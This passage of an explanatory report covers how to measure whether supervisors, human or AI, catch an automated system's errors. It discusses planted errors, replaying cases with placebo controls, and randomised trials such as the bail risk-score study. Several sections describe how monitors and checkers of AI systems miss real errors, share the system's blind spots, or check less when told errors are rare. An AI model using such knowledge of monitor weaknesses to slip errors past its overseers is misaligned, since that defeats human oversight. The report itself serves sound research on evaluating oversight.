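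Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested whether it matters that the error comes from a machine. They gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a pupil's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 already on it. In the harsh version the pupil had four of five answers right and deserved 8, and in the lenient version only one was right and the pupil deserved 2. A list told the teachers which answers were correct. At random, they were told that the mark came from a colleague or from an AI, and then gave a mark of their own. The researchers measured how far this was from the fair mark, so a teacher who left the 5 in place scored 3 and one who fully corrected it scored 0:

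| Planted mark | Average distance if labelled human | Average distance if labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

With a harsh mark, the distance was about 14% larger under the AI label on the raw averages, and 22% larger after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics. With a lenient mark, the difference between the labels could easily be due to chance.

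The label mattered less than teachers' tendency to stay near the mark already on the page. Their own marks missed the fair mark by about half to two-thirds as much as the planted mark did, regardless of who had supposedly given it. Some teachers may have stayed near it deliberately, since several commented that they take illness or learning difficulties into account.

It is less clear why the AI label made a difference. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of it to teachers seeing a harsh AI as more competent. But they report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the human grader in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. They collected the ratings after teachers had seen the mark, and call this part of the evidence suggestive. It is also unclear whether the direction of an error matters in other settings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found no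 difference between false positives and false negatives, but its participants were non-experts doing a simulated medical task and may not have cared which mistake they made.

An auditor should make planted errors appear to come from the same source as real ones, and plant errors in both directions. For example, a supervisor of refund software may readily reverse an overpayment but assume that the software had a good reason to refuse a claim. If the auditor plants only overpayments, she won't find out whether the supervisor catches wrongful refusals.

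Supervisors also miss errors because errors are rare. When people search for something that seldom appears, they become less inclined to report it and miss a larger share of the cases. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported this low-prevalence effect in 2005, and later researchers have found it in baggage screening and medical image classification. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, and the students knew this, they missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells. When cancerous cells were more common, the students missed a smaller share but raised more false alarms.

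Adding more people didn't help. At 10%, the majority verdict of seven students missed more cancerous cells than a typical student working alone, because most students were saying no and a majority vote amplifies the most common answer.

Errors at the refund desk are ten times rarer than the cancerous cells in that experiment. The supervisor won't necessarily miss even more, because she reviews claims rather than images and has alerts to help her. But a second supervisor working in the same conditions may well miss the same errors.

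### How beliefs about reliability change the catch rate

Even someone with no bias at all will check less carefully if they expect few errors. Lijo models this for a person who checks an AI's drafts. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. More checking catches more errors, but each extra minute catches fewer than the last. The best time to stop therefore depends on how often the checker thinks drafts are wrong.

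With the costs from Lijo's earlier example, a checker who knows that 10% of drafts are wrong should spend about 12 minutes on each and will miss about 8% of the errors. If she believes that only 1% are wrong, she will spend less than a minute on each and miss about 85%. She appears to save about 12 minutes per draft, but she loses about 33 once the cost of the missed errors is included.

Lijo tested the idea with an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs, each containing nine figures, against company filings. When the prompt described the drafts as ten times more reliable than they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. When the prompt gave the true error rate, it let none through. The reviewer also checked more as the stated error rate rose, but it switched abruptly between checking and not checking, whereas the model predicts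 a gradual change. Lijo notes that the experiment is not direct evidence about people, but it shows that a supervisor's catch rate can depend on what it has been told about the system, even if the errors and the supervisor stay the same.

### Planting many errors makes people more alert

If people miss errors because they expect few, planting many errors should help them miss fewer. Epping and colleagues tested something close to this on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants again looked for cancerous white blood cells. One third of the images had known answers, and participants were given feedback and ranked on those. The other two thirds were the real work, and the share of those showing a cancerous cell was always 20%.

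The researchers varied only the images with known answers. Some participants saw a cancerous cell in 20% of these images and others in 50%, which raised the share across all images from 20% to 30%. The 20% group missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the real work. The real work had the same share of cancerous cells for both groups, but the 50% group missed fewer of them and raised more false alarms.

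The rise in false alarms suggests that people had mostly become more willing to say yes, rather than better at telling the cells apart. The prizes may have encouraged this. If half of the images that count towards a prize show a cancerous cell, saying yes more often improves the chance of winning. A refund supervisor might respond to a wave of planted errors in the same way. If her rate of false interventions rose from 0.1% to 0.2%, she would delay about 100 more correctly treated customers a month.

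Planted errors can therefore change the catch rate they are supposed to measure. Adding 100 planted errors to the refund desk's month raises the error rate only from 1% to 1.1%. To raise it to 5%, the auditor would have to plant about 4,200. The supervisor might then catch far more than 30% of all errors during the test and return to 30% afterwards.

The added alertness that planted errors cause is less of a problem if the planting never stops. Airport officers see projected threats throughout their working lives, and if they can't tell these from real threats, they should be just as alert to the real ones. Their hit rate then measures how well they perform under permanent testing, which is their normal working condition. A single month of intensive testing at the refund desk would only measure how supervisors perform in an atypical month.

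Known answers can also help correct people's judgements. Epping and colleagues asked some participants for a probability instead of a yes or no. They averaged nine of these estimates for each image and used the images with known answers to correct the group's tendency to guess too low. In the groups where 20% of the known images showed a cancerous cell, this method missed about 9% of cancerous cells, with about 3% false alarms. Combining nine yes-or-no answers in the same conditions missed 28%.

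### Silent defects in a coding agent's work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a coding agent's code. Each of 36 participants did six Python tasks with the agent and could inspect, test and change its code before handing it in. The code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the automatic tests fail in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, where it broke a requirement but passed the tests. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

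Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a result (39%). In 34 of the 43 missed cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. An organisation would therefore have learned very little by asking its supervisors how well they were doing.

People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they fixed the defect, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Using keystrokes to measure careful review could therefore rank the less careful reviews higher. The share of defects fixed rose with Python skill, from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

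The results also suggest that alertness comes and goes. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of the rise, because everyone saw their results before the second round. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when there was a correct task in between. These numbers are small, but they fit one person's remark in an earlier interview that discovering an invented citation "snapped me out of it".

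Two thirds of the agent's solutions in this experiment were defective. A developer whose agent is nearly always right has much less reason to be suspicious, so the catch rate in ordinary work could well be lower than 39%. The figure also depends heavily on the choice of tasks, because participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in one task and 8% in another.

### When planted errors are the wrong mix

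That spread between tasks points to the main weakness of planted errors. Suppose the refund supervisor catches 90% of easy errors, such as refusing a claim when the courier has already confirmed the loss. She catches only 10% of subtle ones, such as refusing a claim when the courier recorded a delivery but left the parcel at the wrong address. Easy errors are easier to invent, so the auditor plants 80 of them and 20 subtle ones. In real work, the proportions are the other way round:

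| | Easy errors | Subtle errors | Overall catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% |
| Real errors | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26% |

The supervisor performs the same in both rows, but the auditor would report a catch rate nearly three times too high. Planting more errors in the same proportions would make the auditor more confident in that rate without making it more accurate.

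*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in scientific papers and found that one AI reviewer, GPT-5.5, caught 80% of numerical errors but only 22% of citation errors. Its overall score was 60.5%, close to the unweighted average of its catch rates for the four error types tested. If three quarters of real errors were in citations and the rest were numerical, it would catch about 37% of them at the same rates.

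People who plant errors tend to choose small, tidy ones. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), a study of 917 students who received AI-generated code with bugs, the planted bugs were mostly small changes in one place. Errors that look natural aren't necessarily representative of real ones. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) found that annotators mistook 84% of AI-generated faulty programs for students' work and rated them as more plausible than the real ones. But the AI's errors fell mostly into two categories, while the students' were much more varied. A planted refund error could likewise look real to the supervisor every time and still be the wrong kind of error to test.

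Planted errors can also be easier to catch than real ones, even when the surrounding material is identical. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve AI models as reviewers of code that describes computer chips. Each model reviewed two versions of each of 42 designs, one with a planted bug and one with a real bug that an AI had made while writing the code. The models missed 9 of 504 planted bugs and 28 of 504 real ones, about three times as many, although the catch rates of 98% and 94% look similar. This is possibly because a planted bug often changes a single visible symbol, while a real one sits inside code that an AI generated to look right.

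Ghanem proposes using this kind of ratio to measure whether a checker shares the blind spots of the system it checks. The checker's miss rate on the system's own errors is divided by its miss rate on errors that somebody else planted:

ratio = miss rate on the system's own errors ÷ miss rate on independently planted errors

A ratio of 1 means the checker misses both sets of errors equally often, and a higher ratio suggests the checker and the system tend to fail on the same cases. The ratio is about 3 for the chip reviewers. But it would also be above 1 if the planted errors were easier for everyone to catch, so it can't show that the checker and the system share weaknesses unless the two sets of errors are about equally hard.

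Automated checks can do much worse on real errors than on planted ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) studied a system that answers questions from a database and withholds answers that fail its checks. The researchers planted eight kinds of error in correct answers. Fixed-rule checks stopped every planted error of the kind they were designed for, and checks using an AI judge stopped 70% to 90%. But the system withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers it produced itself. It also withheld a third to two-fifths of the unaltered correct answers used for comparison, so it was not much more likely to stop a real mistake than a correct answer.

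*Beyond Imitation* (2026) also found that AI systems that review scientific papers did worse on real mistakes than on planted contradictions. All these comparisons tested AI models or automated checks. Human supervisors may respond differently, but an auditor has no good reason to assume they catch real and planted errors equally often.

### Planting past errors and reweighting the results

The auditor can make the test more realistic by planting errors that really happened. For example, she can take a wrong refusal from last year, change the names and dates, and send it through again. Software engineers do something similar when they test programs by planting faults. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) describes G-SWFIT, a method that bases its planted faults on defects found in working software, such as a missing function call or a wrong parameter. Whether a planted fault is representative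 depends on its type, but also on where it is, what triggers it, the code around it and how the program then fails.

The source of the past errors also matters. If the auditor takes them from the intervention log, she is testing the supervisor on errors that the supervisor or a predecessor has already caught, and the result will probably overstate how well the supervisor catches errors. The astrophysics test has a mild version of this problem, because 11 of its 65 planted defects came from objections that the AI reviewer had raised in earlier work. A blind re-check of untouched decisions is a better source, because it turns up errors that the supervisor missed the first time.

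*VADE* (2026) shows how much results can differ when the errors are real. The VADE system uses AI to produce analyses, then checks each one by having an AI reproduce it independently. The researchers tested whether AI inspectors that only read the analysis and its evidence would find defects that reproduction had uncovered. The inspectors found 57%, partly found some others and missed 32% entirely. They found most numerical errors but missed 7 of 12 conclusions that went further than the evidence. Fixing 29 of the 42 missed defects had required changing the main conclusion. The test includes only defects that reproduction found, so it can't show how the inspectors would do on errors that reproduction misses.

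The auditor can also keep her planted errors and correct for the mix. She calculates a catch rate for each type and weights it by that type's share of real errors:

catch rate = (share of type 1 × catch rate for type 1) + (share of type 2 × catch rate for type 2) + …

With catch rates of 90% for easy errors and 10% for hard ones, and real shares of 20% and 80%, this gives the correct 26%. The auditor has to get the shares from outside the test, for example from the errors in a re-checked random sample together with those the supervisor caught. The result depends heavily on these shares. If the auditor knows only that between 10% and 30% of real errors are easy, the overall catch rate could be anywhere from 18% to 34%.

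An auditor with a random sample could work out the overall catch rate without planting errors. Planting is still useful because 1,000 untouched decisions might contain only 7 errors, too few to show which types the supervisor misses. With 50 planted errors of each type, the auditor could easily tell a 90% catch rate from a 10% one, and the shop would know to concentrate on misdelivered parcels. Reweighting doesn't help if the planted errors within a type are easier to catch than the real ones, as they were for the chip reviewers.

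Neither method covers errors nobody has thought of. Suppose 10% of the refund software's real errors are of a type the auditor doesn't know about, and the supervisor catches 26% of the rest. Her overall catch rate could be anywhere from about 23%, if she misses all the errors of the unknown type, to about 33%, if she catches them all. Planting more errors won't narrow that range until somebody discovers the unknown type.

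## Replaying cases to measure what an intervention changed

Re-checks and planted errors measure how many errors a supervisor finds, but not whether her interventions improve the outcome. Suppose an AI agent at the refund desk is about to refuse a £30 claim for a lost parcel, and the supervisor tells it to pay. Refusing would have been wrong, so a re-checker would count a caught error. But the agent might have looked up the courier's record a minute later and changed its own decision. It might also refuse the claim again after the supervisor has moved on. To measure what the intervention changed, an auditor has to find out what would have happened without it. If a computer system does the work, the auditor can sometimes do this by replaying the case.

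### How replay works

A replay has five steps:

1. Restore the case to its exact state just before the intervention.
2. Apply the intervention and let the system finish the case on its own.
3. Restore the same state again, let the system take its original action, and let it finish.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
5. Subtract the success rate without the intervention from the success rate with it.

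Software with fixed rules does the same thing every time, so one run with the intervention and one without are enough. AI agents usually choose their actions partly at random, so an agent that failed a task once may succeed on a second attempt from the same starting point, even if no one intervenes.

Step 3 is necessary even if the auditor already has a record of the system failing on its own. If she replayed failed cases only with an intervention, some would succeed by luck, and she would wrongly attribute those successes to the intervention. *ReplayRCA*, a benchmark that scores language models as supervisors of AI agents, calls step 3 a paired placebo. It restored failed runs at randomly chosen steps and let the agents repeat their own actions, and 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

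The placebo matters even more with a capable agent. The researchers also tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, but it repeatedly failed only three of 70 tasks. When they replayed those three failures without changing anything, the agent succeeded in 60%, 80% and 80% of the attempts, so almost any intervention would have appeared to rescue it.

### One case worked through

The agents in *ReplayRCA* work in the simulated back office of an online retailer, where they issue refunds, cancel orders, adjust stock and write to customers. A program compares the final records with the correct result, and refunds must match to the cent, so nobody has to judge whether a run succeeded.

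In one failed run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It issued the refunds but never sent the customer an adequate e-mail. The researchers gave the full record to 13 language models and asked each to replace one of the agent's actions. Two of the models rewrote the e-mail in a way that led to success in 4 of 5 continuations. With the agent's own e-mail, 1 of 5 succeeded. The effect is therefore

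4/5 − 1/5 = 80% − 20% = 60 percentage points

When the models supervise live, the benchmark also charges 5 points for each intervention, which would leave 55.

Ten runs are too few to be confident in that figure. If the e-mail made no difference and five of the ten runs would have succeeded anyway, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 21% of the time. A 95% confidence interval for the effect, calculated with a method suited to small samples, is about 0 to 83 points, or −5 to 78 after subtracting the charge. With 50 runs in each group, and 40 successes in one against 10 in the other, the interval would be about 42 to 72 points before the charge.

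An intervention can also do harm. A third model replaced a correct refund by the agent with a larger one. All five continuations with the larger refund failed, while 3 of 5 succeeded when the agent repeated its own refund, an effect of −60 percentage points. Someone who read only the record of the failed run could easily have mistaken the change for a sensible correction.

An auditor assessing a supervisor, rather than settling a dispute about one case, should generally replay more cases instead of replaying each case more often. The averages over 62 failed runs in *ReplayRCA* have a margin of error of about 10 points. Using one continuation of each kind instead of five changed a model's average by only 3.2 points, because the cases differ so much.

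### Replaying live supervision

In the live part of the benchmark, five language models supervised 87 recorded runs, of which 62 had failed and 25 had succeeded. The supervisor saw the run up to each irreversible action, such as a refund or an e-mail, and could let the action go ahead or replace it. It could intervene only once per run, and nobody told it how the run had ended. The researchers then replayed each intervention five times and its placebo five times. A supervisor's net score is its average effect over all 87 runs, after subtracting 5 points for each intervention:

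| Supervisor | Failing runs with an intervention | Average effect on failing runs | False alarms on succeeding runs | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | +45.5 points | 2 of 25 | +29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | +43.5 points | 3 of 25 | +27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | +35.5 points | 1 of 25 | +21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | +32.9 points | 8 of 25 | +19.7 |
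| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | +30.6 points | 3 of 25 | +18.1 |

Each supervisor stepped in on at least 95% of the failing runs, but their interventions raised the agents' success rate by only 31 to 46 percentage points. They often acted at the wrong moment or chose an action that didn't solve the problem. Counting interventions would therefore have overstated how much the supervisors helped. The differences between supervisors are uncertain, since only three of the ten pairs differed by more than chance could easily explain.

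GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest live score, although it was among the best at explaining failures afterwards. When it received the full record of the same 62 runs and knew that they had failed, its corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points, compared with 30.6 points when it intervened live. The other three models that did both tasks showed no clear difference between live and after-the-fact corrections.

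GPT-6.1 Sol tended to intervene early, and 81% of its live interventions on failing runs made the agent read a document or an order, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. After reading, the agent still had to make the decision and could repeat its mistake. If people have the same difficulty, a shop that picks its refund supervisor for her skill at analysing last month's errors may choose the wrong person. This is only a possibility, because the finding comes from one model.

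All the supervisors in this experiment were models, so the scores don't show how well human supervisors would do. The researchers also kept only runs with stable outcomes. They kept a failed run only if the agent failed at least two of three attempts at the task and recovered in at most one of five replays without help. They kept a successful run only if at least four of five replays succeeded. This makes the effect of an intervention easier to see, but it leaves out occasional slips that an agent often corrects by itself. Intervening on those slips would probably achieve less. Of the 62 failing runs, 41 came from a single agent, and all 62 came from one simulated workplace.

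### Charging for interruptions

With the 5-point charge, an intervention is worth making only if it raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. At the refund desk, if a correct decision on a £30 claim is worth £30, 5 points are worth £1.50, which would pay for five minutes of a supervisor who earns £18 an hour. A shop should base the charge on its own costs.

In *ReplayRCA*, the five supervisors ranked in the same order whether the charge was 0, 5, 10 or 20 points. False alarms did almost no damage beyond the charge, because the supervisor usually issued its own version of a refund or an e-mail and the agent still completed the task. Unnecessary interruptions can do more harm elsewhere, as in the programming tasks described earlier, where they could derail a run that was going well.

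The mix of runs matters more than these results suggest. In the benchmark, 71% of the runs were heading for failure, whereas only 1% of decisions at the refund desk are wrong. Suppose GPT-6 Luna supervised 100 runs, one of them failing, and still intervened on about a third of the good ones. It would gain about 33 points on the failing run and perhaps 80 on the other 99, since its average effect on good runs was 0.8 points. But it would lose more than 160 points in penalties for its roughly 33 interventions, so the agents would do better without it.

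Replay can also show that an intervention was unnecessary even though its recommender knew the right answer. Pal, Ji and Srihari (2026), in *DICE*, examined recommendations for when a maths tutor should step in. They compared a simulated student's next response after each recommended intervention with its response when the tutor let it continue. Nearly half of the interventions had no benefit or made things worse. Pal and colleagues suggest that whoever recommends intervening usually knows the solution, which makes stepping in look justified. Their own tutor applies a penalty to intervening when it chooses its next action, and it rarely interrupted students who were already right.

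These results also depend on two language models, one that played the student and another that judged the student's progress. The comparison covers only the student's next response, so it would miss a hint that slowed the student at first but helped with a later problem.

### Simulating what would have followed a driver's takeover

California's disengagement reports recorded that a safety driver took over, but not what the car would have done otherwise. Developers can estimate this by simulation. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how the self-driving company Waymo simulated the path the car would have taken without the takeover, using the software the car was running at the time. Waymo then checked whether the simulated car would have overlapped with the recorded positions of other road users.

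The data cover more than 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, mostly from 2019. Waymo counted 47 collisions and minor contacts, of which 18 happened on the road and 29 occurred only in simulation. The 29 are an estimate of the contacts that safety drivers prevented by taking over. They make up 62% of the total, but the drivers may have prevented a larger share of the preventable contacts, because some of the 18 real ones may have been impossible for any driver to prevent, such as another car hitting a stationary Waymo from behind.

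The estimate of 29 depends on how other people would have behaved. If a van starts to pull in front of the car and the safety driver takes over and brakes, the van's driver may see the gap and complete the manoeuvre. If the car had kept its speed, the van's driver might have waited. A simulation that moves the van along its recorded path would then show a collision that would never have happened. The recorded path can also hide a collision that the takeover didn't need to prevent, because another driver swerved out of the way of the real car. Waymo therefore also modelled how other road users would have behaved when they would probably have reacted differently, so the result depends on that model.

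An auditor judging a takeover needs to replay it with the software version that the driver was supervising, because a later version might have handled the van without help. For the same reason, figures from 2019 are weak evidence of how often Waymo's current cars need a driver.

Waymo uses simulations of this kind to estimate collision rates and compare them with those of human drivers. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company checks the assumptions behind its simulations on closed courses, and considers neither simulation nor real driving enough on its own to decide whether a car is ready.

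### Judging continuations when nobody can restore the patient

In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems the records of real admissions and teaching cases in stages. At each stage, the system recommended tests and treatment using only what was known by then. When a system made its first serious error, the researchers froze the case and continued it from there in four ways: with no feedback, with a bare instruction to reconsider, with a structured correction that explained the problem and what to do, and with the same correction in ordinary prose. Clinicians judged what followed, since a replay can restore a patient's records but not the patient's condition.

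Three people with clinical backgrounds independently rated the continuations for each of 150 errors. To keep the ratings blind, they saw the continuations in random order, labelled only A to D, and saw the correction only after submitting their ratings. Senior physicians settled the largest disagreements.

| Feedback after the error | Error resolved at the next stage | New, potentially unsafe problem within two stages |
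|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Instruction to reconsider | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Structured correction | 73.6% | 30.2% |

The continuations without feedback serve as a control. The systems fixed about a quarter of the errors when told to reconsider, but they fixed almost as many without feedback, so most of those fixes can't be credited to the instruction. The structured correction raised the share of errors fixed by about 50 percentage points, and the prose version worked equally well. A supervisor who only presses a reject button may therefore change very little, even if she is right every time.

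The corrections also came with more new problems. Chen and colleagues suspect that the systems kept using advice after new test results had made it outdated. If the researchers had checked only whether the original error disappeared, the corrections would have seemed much safer than they were, so an auditor has to decide how far to follow each case.

Expert judgement is a weaker standard than a program that checks refunds to the cent. In a separate pilot, ten annotators rated the same 50 errors, and their agreement on whether a decision could cause moderate or severe harm was only 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AI judge had selected the 150 errors in the main study, and the clinicians confirmed only 84 of them as errors. On those 84, the structured correction beat the bare instruction by 54 points, slightly more than the 49 points across all 150.

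A model also drafted the corrections, so the study doesn't measure how well doctors supervise. No patient received the recommended treatment, either. The replay followed the original hospital record, so a system got no result if it requested a test that the real doctors had never ordered.

### People outside the system and cases nobody touched

Replay works best when a computer contains everything that matters. *ReplayRCA* could restore its retailer completely because the customers, orders and stock are all data. Before each replay, it repeated every earlier action and checked that every response matched the original exactly.

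A real shop can restore its database, but it can't undo the fact that a customer read the refusal and complained to her bank. It would have to simulate her reply, and the result would depend on that simulation, just as Waymo's results depend on how it simulates other road users. The replay also has to run on a copy that can't send payments or e-mails, or it will pay real customers twice. If the agent's provider has since updated the underlying model, the shop may no longer be able to run the version that made the error. When people outside the system largely determine the outcome, randomly withholding some interventions gives better evidence than a replay, if the shop can do so safely.

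Replaying the refund desk's 400 logged interventions would show how many of the 300 corrections made a difference and how much harm the 100 false interventions did, but nothing about the 700 missed errors. To include those, the auditor has to re-check a random sample of untouched decisions and replay each error found, with and without a correction. Suppose the re-check again finds 7 errors in 1,000 decisions, and the replays show that a correction would have changed the outcome in 5 of the 7. Scaled up, that is very roughly 500 missed errors a month that an intervention could have put right.

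The person who chooses the correction for a case where the supervisor didn't intervene should see only what the supervisor could have seen at the time. Otherwise the replay will measure how much a supervisor could have prevented with hindsight. For GPT-6.1 Sol, that was considerably more than it prevented live.

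## Randomised experiments on supervision

When replay is unreliable because customers, patients or other drivers help determine the outcome, an auditor can randomly split live cases into two groups, handle each group differently and compare the results. The random split should give both groups about the same share of bad cases, which avoids confounding by indication.

### Three things to randomise

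An auditor can randomise whether anyone supervises a case, whether the supervisor gets an aid such as an alert, or whether the supervisor's intended intervention goes ahead.

| What the auditor randomises | Groups at the refund desk | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Claims the supervisor can act on, and claims that never reach her | How much supervision reduces errors or losses overall |
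| An aid | Claims with a new alert, and claims without it | Whether the alert helps her |
| Carrying out an intervention | Reversals that the software carries out, and reversals that it holds back | Whether her interventions improve the cases she picks |

A good result on one of these doesn't imply a good result on the others. A new alert might help a supervisor who still misses most errors, and her interventions might all be worthwhile even if she makes very few.

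### A trial of risk scores in bail hearings

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomised the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), an aid for judges. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond (a promise to return to court) or to require cash bail. The PSA uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

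In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival. If the number was even, court staff gave the judge a printout of the scores and the recommendation. Otherwise, the judge decided without them. Prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either group because only the clerk knew which numbers were coming up. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019.

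Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used interim data from the trial to compare the judge alone, the judge with the PSA and the PSA alone. The data cover 1,891 first arrests, 943 without the printout and 948 with it. They count two kinds of error. A wrongful release is a signature bond followed by the bad outcome, such as a new crime. Unnecessary bail is cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. The overall measure is

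classification risk = share wrongly released + ℓ × share unnecessarily bailed

where ℓ is how bad unnecessary bail is compared with a wrongful release. If ℓ is 1, this is the misclassification rate, the share of all decisions that were wrong.

Giving the judge the PSA made no statistically significant difference to either kind of error or to their total. The judge's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation in about 24% of cases when the judge saw the PSA and 30% when the judge did not. But the judge imposed cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way.

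The PSA alone would have been harsher than the judge, as it recommended cash bail in 36% of cases. It would have led to more unnecessary bail, with no clear difference in wrongful releases. Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the PSA alone performs worse than the judge, but for new crimes this depends on how the two errors are weighted. The judge alone was clearly better only if unnecessary bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as a wrongful release, and the comparison is inconclusive if they count equally. For new violent crimes, the threshold was 0.35 in an earlier version of the analysis, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024), so the judge was better even with equal weights. The PSA alone was not clearly better at any weight they tried.

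Llama 3, a language model long since overtaken by newer ones, was given the same cases to decide. It too would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge.

These results come from one county and about 40% of the trial's cases, but they fit the wider literature. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on risk scores in criminal courts and find that the scores have had at most modest effects on decisions. They also find that judges often override the scores and that there is limited evidence on when this helps.

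An aid may still help in a minority of cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that the judge should see the PSA only when the risk scores are fairly high and it also flags a risk of violence. Following this rule would lower the misclassification rate by only about one percentage point.

### Why the difference can be estimated when the levels can't

Because bail decisions have selective labels, the researchers don't know how much bail was unnecessary in either group. They can still estimate how much the PSA changed that amount.

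The figures below illustrate the method using counts from Imai and colleagues' paper. They don't reproduce Ben-Michael and colleagues' later result, which is based on slightly updated outcomes.

| Share of cases | Without the PSA | With the PSA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% | −1.1 points |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% | +0.7 points |
| Cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% | +0.4 points |

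The first row gives the wrongful releases directly. For unnecessary bail, the argument starts from everyone who would not have offended on a signature bond. The judge either released them correctly or bailed them unnecessarily, so

share who would not have offended = share correctly released + share unnecessarily bailed

Nobody knows the share on the left, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance. If it is 60%, unnecessary bail was 60 − 52.4 = 7.6% without the PSA and 60 − 53.1 = 6.9% with it. If it is 70%, the figures are 17.6% and 16.9%. Either way, unnecessary bail fell by 0.7 points, because the unknown share cancels when one group is subtracted from the other:

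change in unnecessary bail = −(change in correct releases)

The misclassification rate, which combines the two kinds of error, fell by about 1.7 percentage points with the PSA (1.07 + 0.67 before rounding). Without the PSA, the rate could be between about 23% and 48%, depending on how many of the people given cash bail would have offended. A simple 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 5.5, so on these figures the PSA could have done some good or some harm.

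The calculation assumes that the PSA affects people's behaviour only through the judge's decision. This assumption would fail if the judge told arrestees about their scores and some behaved differently as a result. The calculation also assumes that seeing the PSA in one case doesn't change how the judge decides the next.

### Why the comparison with the PSA alone gives only a range

No group in the trial had its cases decided by the PSA alone, so the researchers had to work out what would have happened if the judge had always followed it. In the group without the printout, the 943 cases divide as follows:

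| Judge's decision | PSA recommendation | Cases | What the researchers can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | Both were right or both were wrong |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 | Who was right, because the person was released |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | Both were right or both were wrong |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 | Nothing about who was right |

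The 510 cases and the 149 cases cancel out of the comparison because the judge and the PSA agreed on them. The uncertainty comes from the 89 cases. If none of those 89 people would have offended on a signature bond, the judge made 89 errors that the PSA would have avoided. If all of them would have offended, the PSA would have made 89 errors that the judge avoided. The gap between the judge and the PSA can therefore shift by 178 errors in 943 cases, or about 19 percentage points.

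The other group narrows this range. Apart from chance differences, both groups contain the same mix of people. A judge who had seen the PSA imposed bail against its advice in only 70 of 948 cases, so more of the people whom the PSA would have released were released, and the researchers could see how they behaved. Recording more about each defendant can narrow the range further, but getting a single figure would require letting the PSA decide some cases by itself.

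### What carries over to supervision by exception

The cancelling argument also works at the refund desk. Suppose the shop adds a new alert to a random half of its claims. Both halves contain about the same number of wrong decisions, and the supervisor either catches or misses each one. An increase in caught errors therefore means an equal fall in missed errors:

| | Without the new alert | With the new alert |
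|---|---|---|
| Claims | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Caught errors | 150 | 200 |
| False interventions | 50 | 90 |

The alert reduced missed errors by about 50, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 87, and caused about 40 more false interventions. The auditor can estimate both effects by re-checking only the 490 interventions. As in the earlier comparison of two supervisors, she learns only the ratio of the catch rates, so she knows that the alert raised the rate by a third but not what the rate was without it.

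We can learn little about supervision by exception from the bail results themselves, because the judge had to decide every case. The trial tested whether a score improves the judgement of someone already looking at the file. It couldn't test whether the judge would have noticed that a case needed attention, and not noticing may be the most common way a refund supervisor fails.

A supervisor who chooses her own cases has limited attention, so if the new alert draws her towards one half of the claims, she may look less at the other half and miss errors there that she used to catch. The alert would then seem to help even if she caught no more errors overall. The shop can reduce this problem by switching the alert on and off for whole days chosen at random, but it would need more claims because errors come in clusters.

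The shop has an advantage over the court because its software already decides claims by itself. The shop could leave a random group of claims unsupervised and measure directly how well the software does alone.

### How many cases a trial needs

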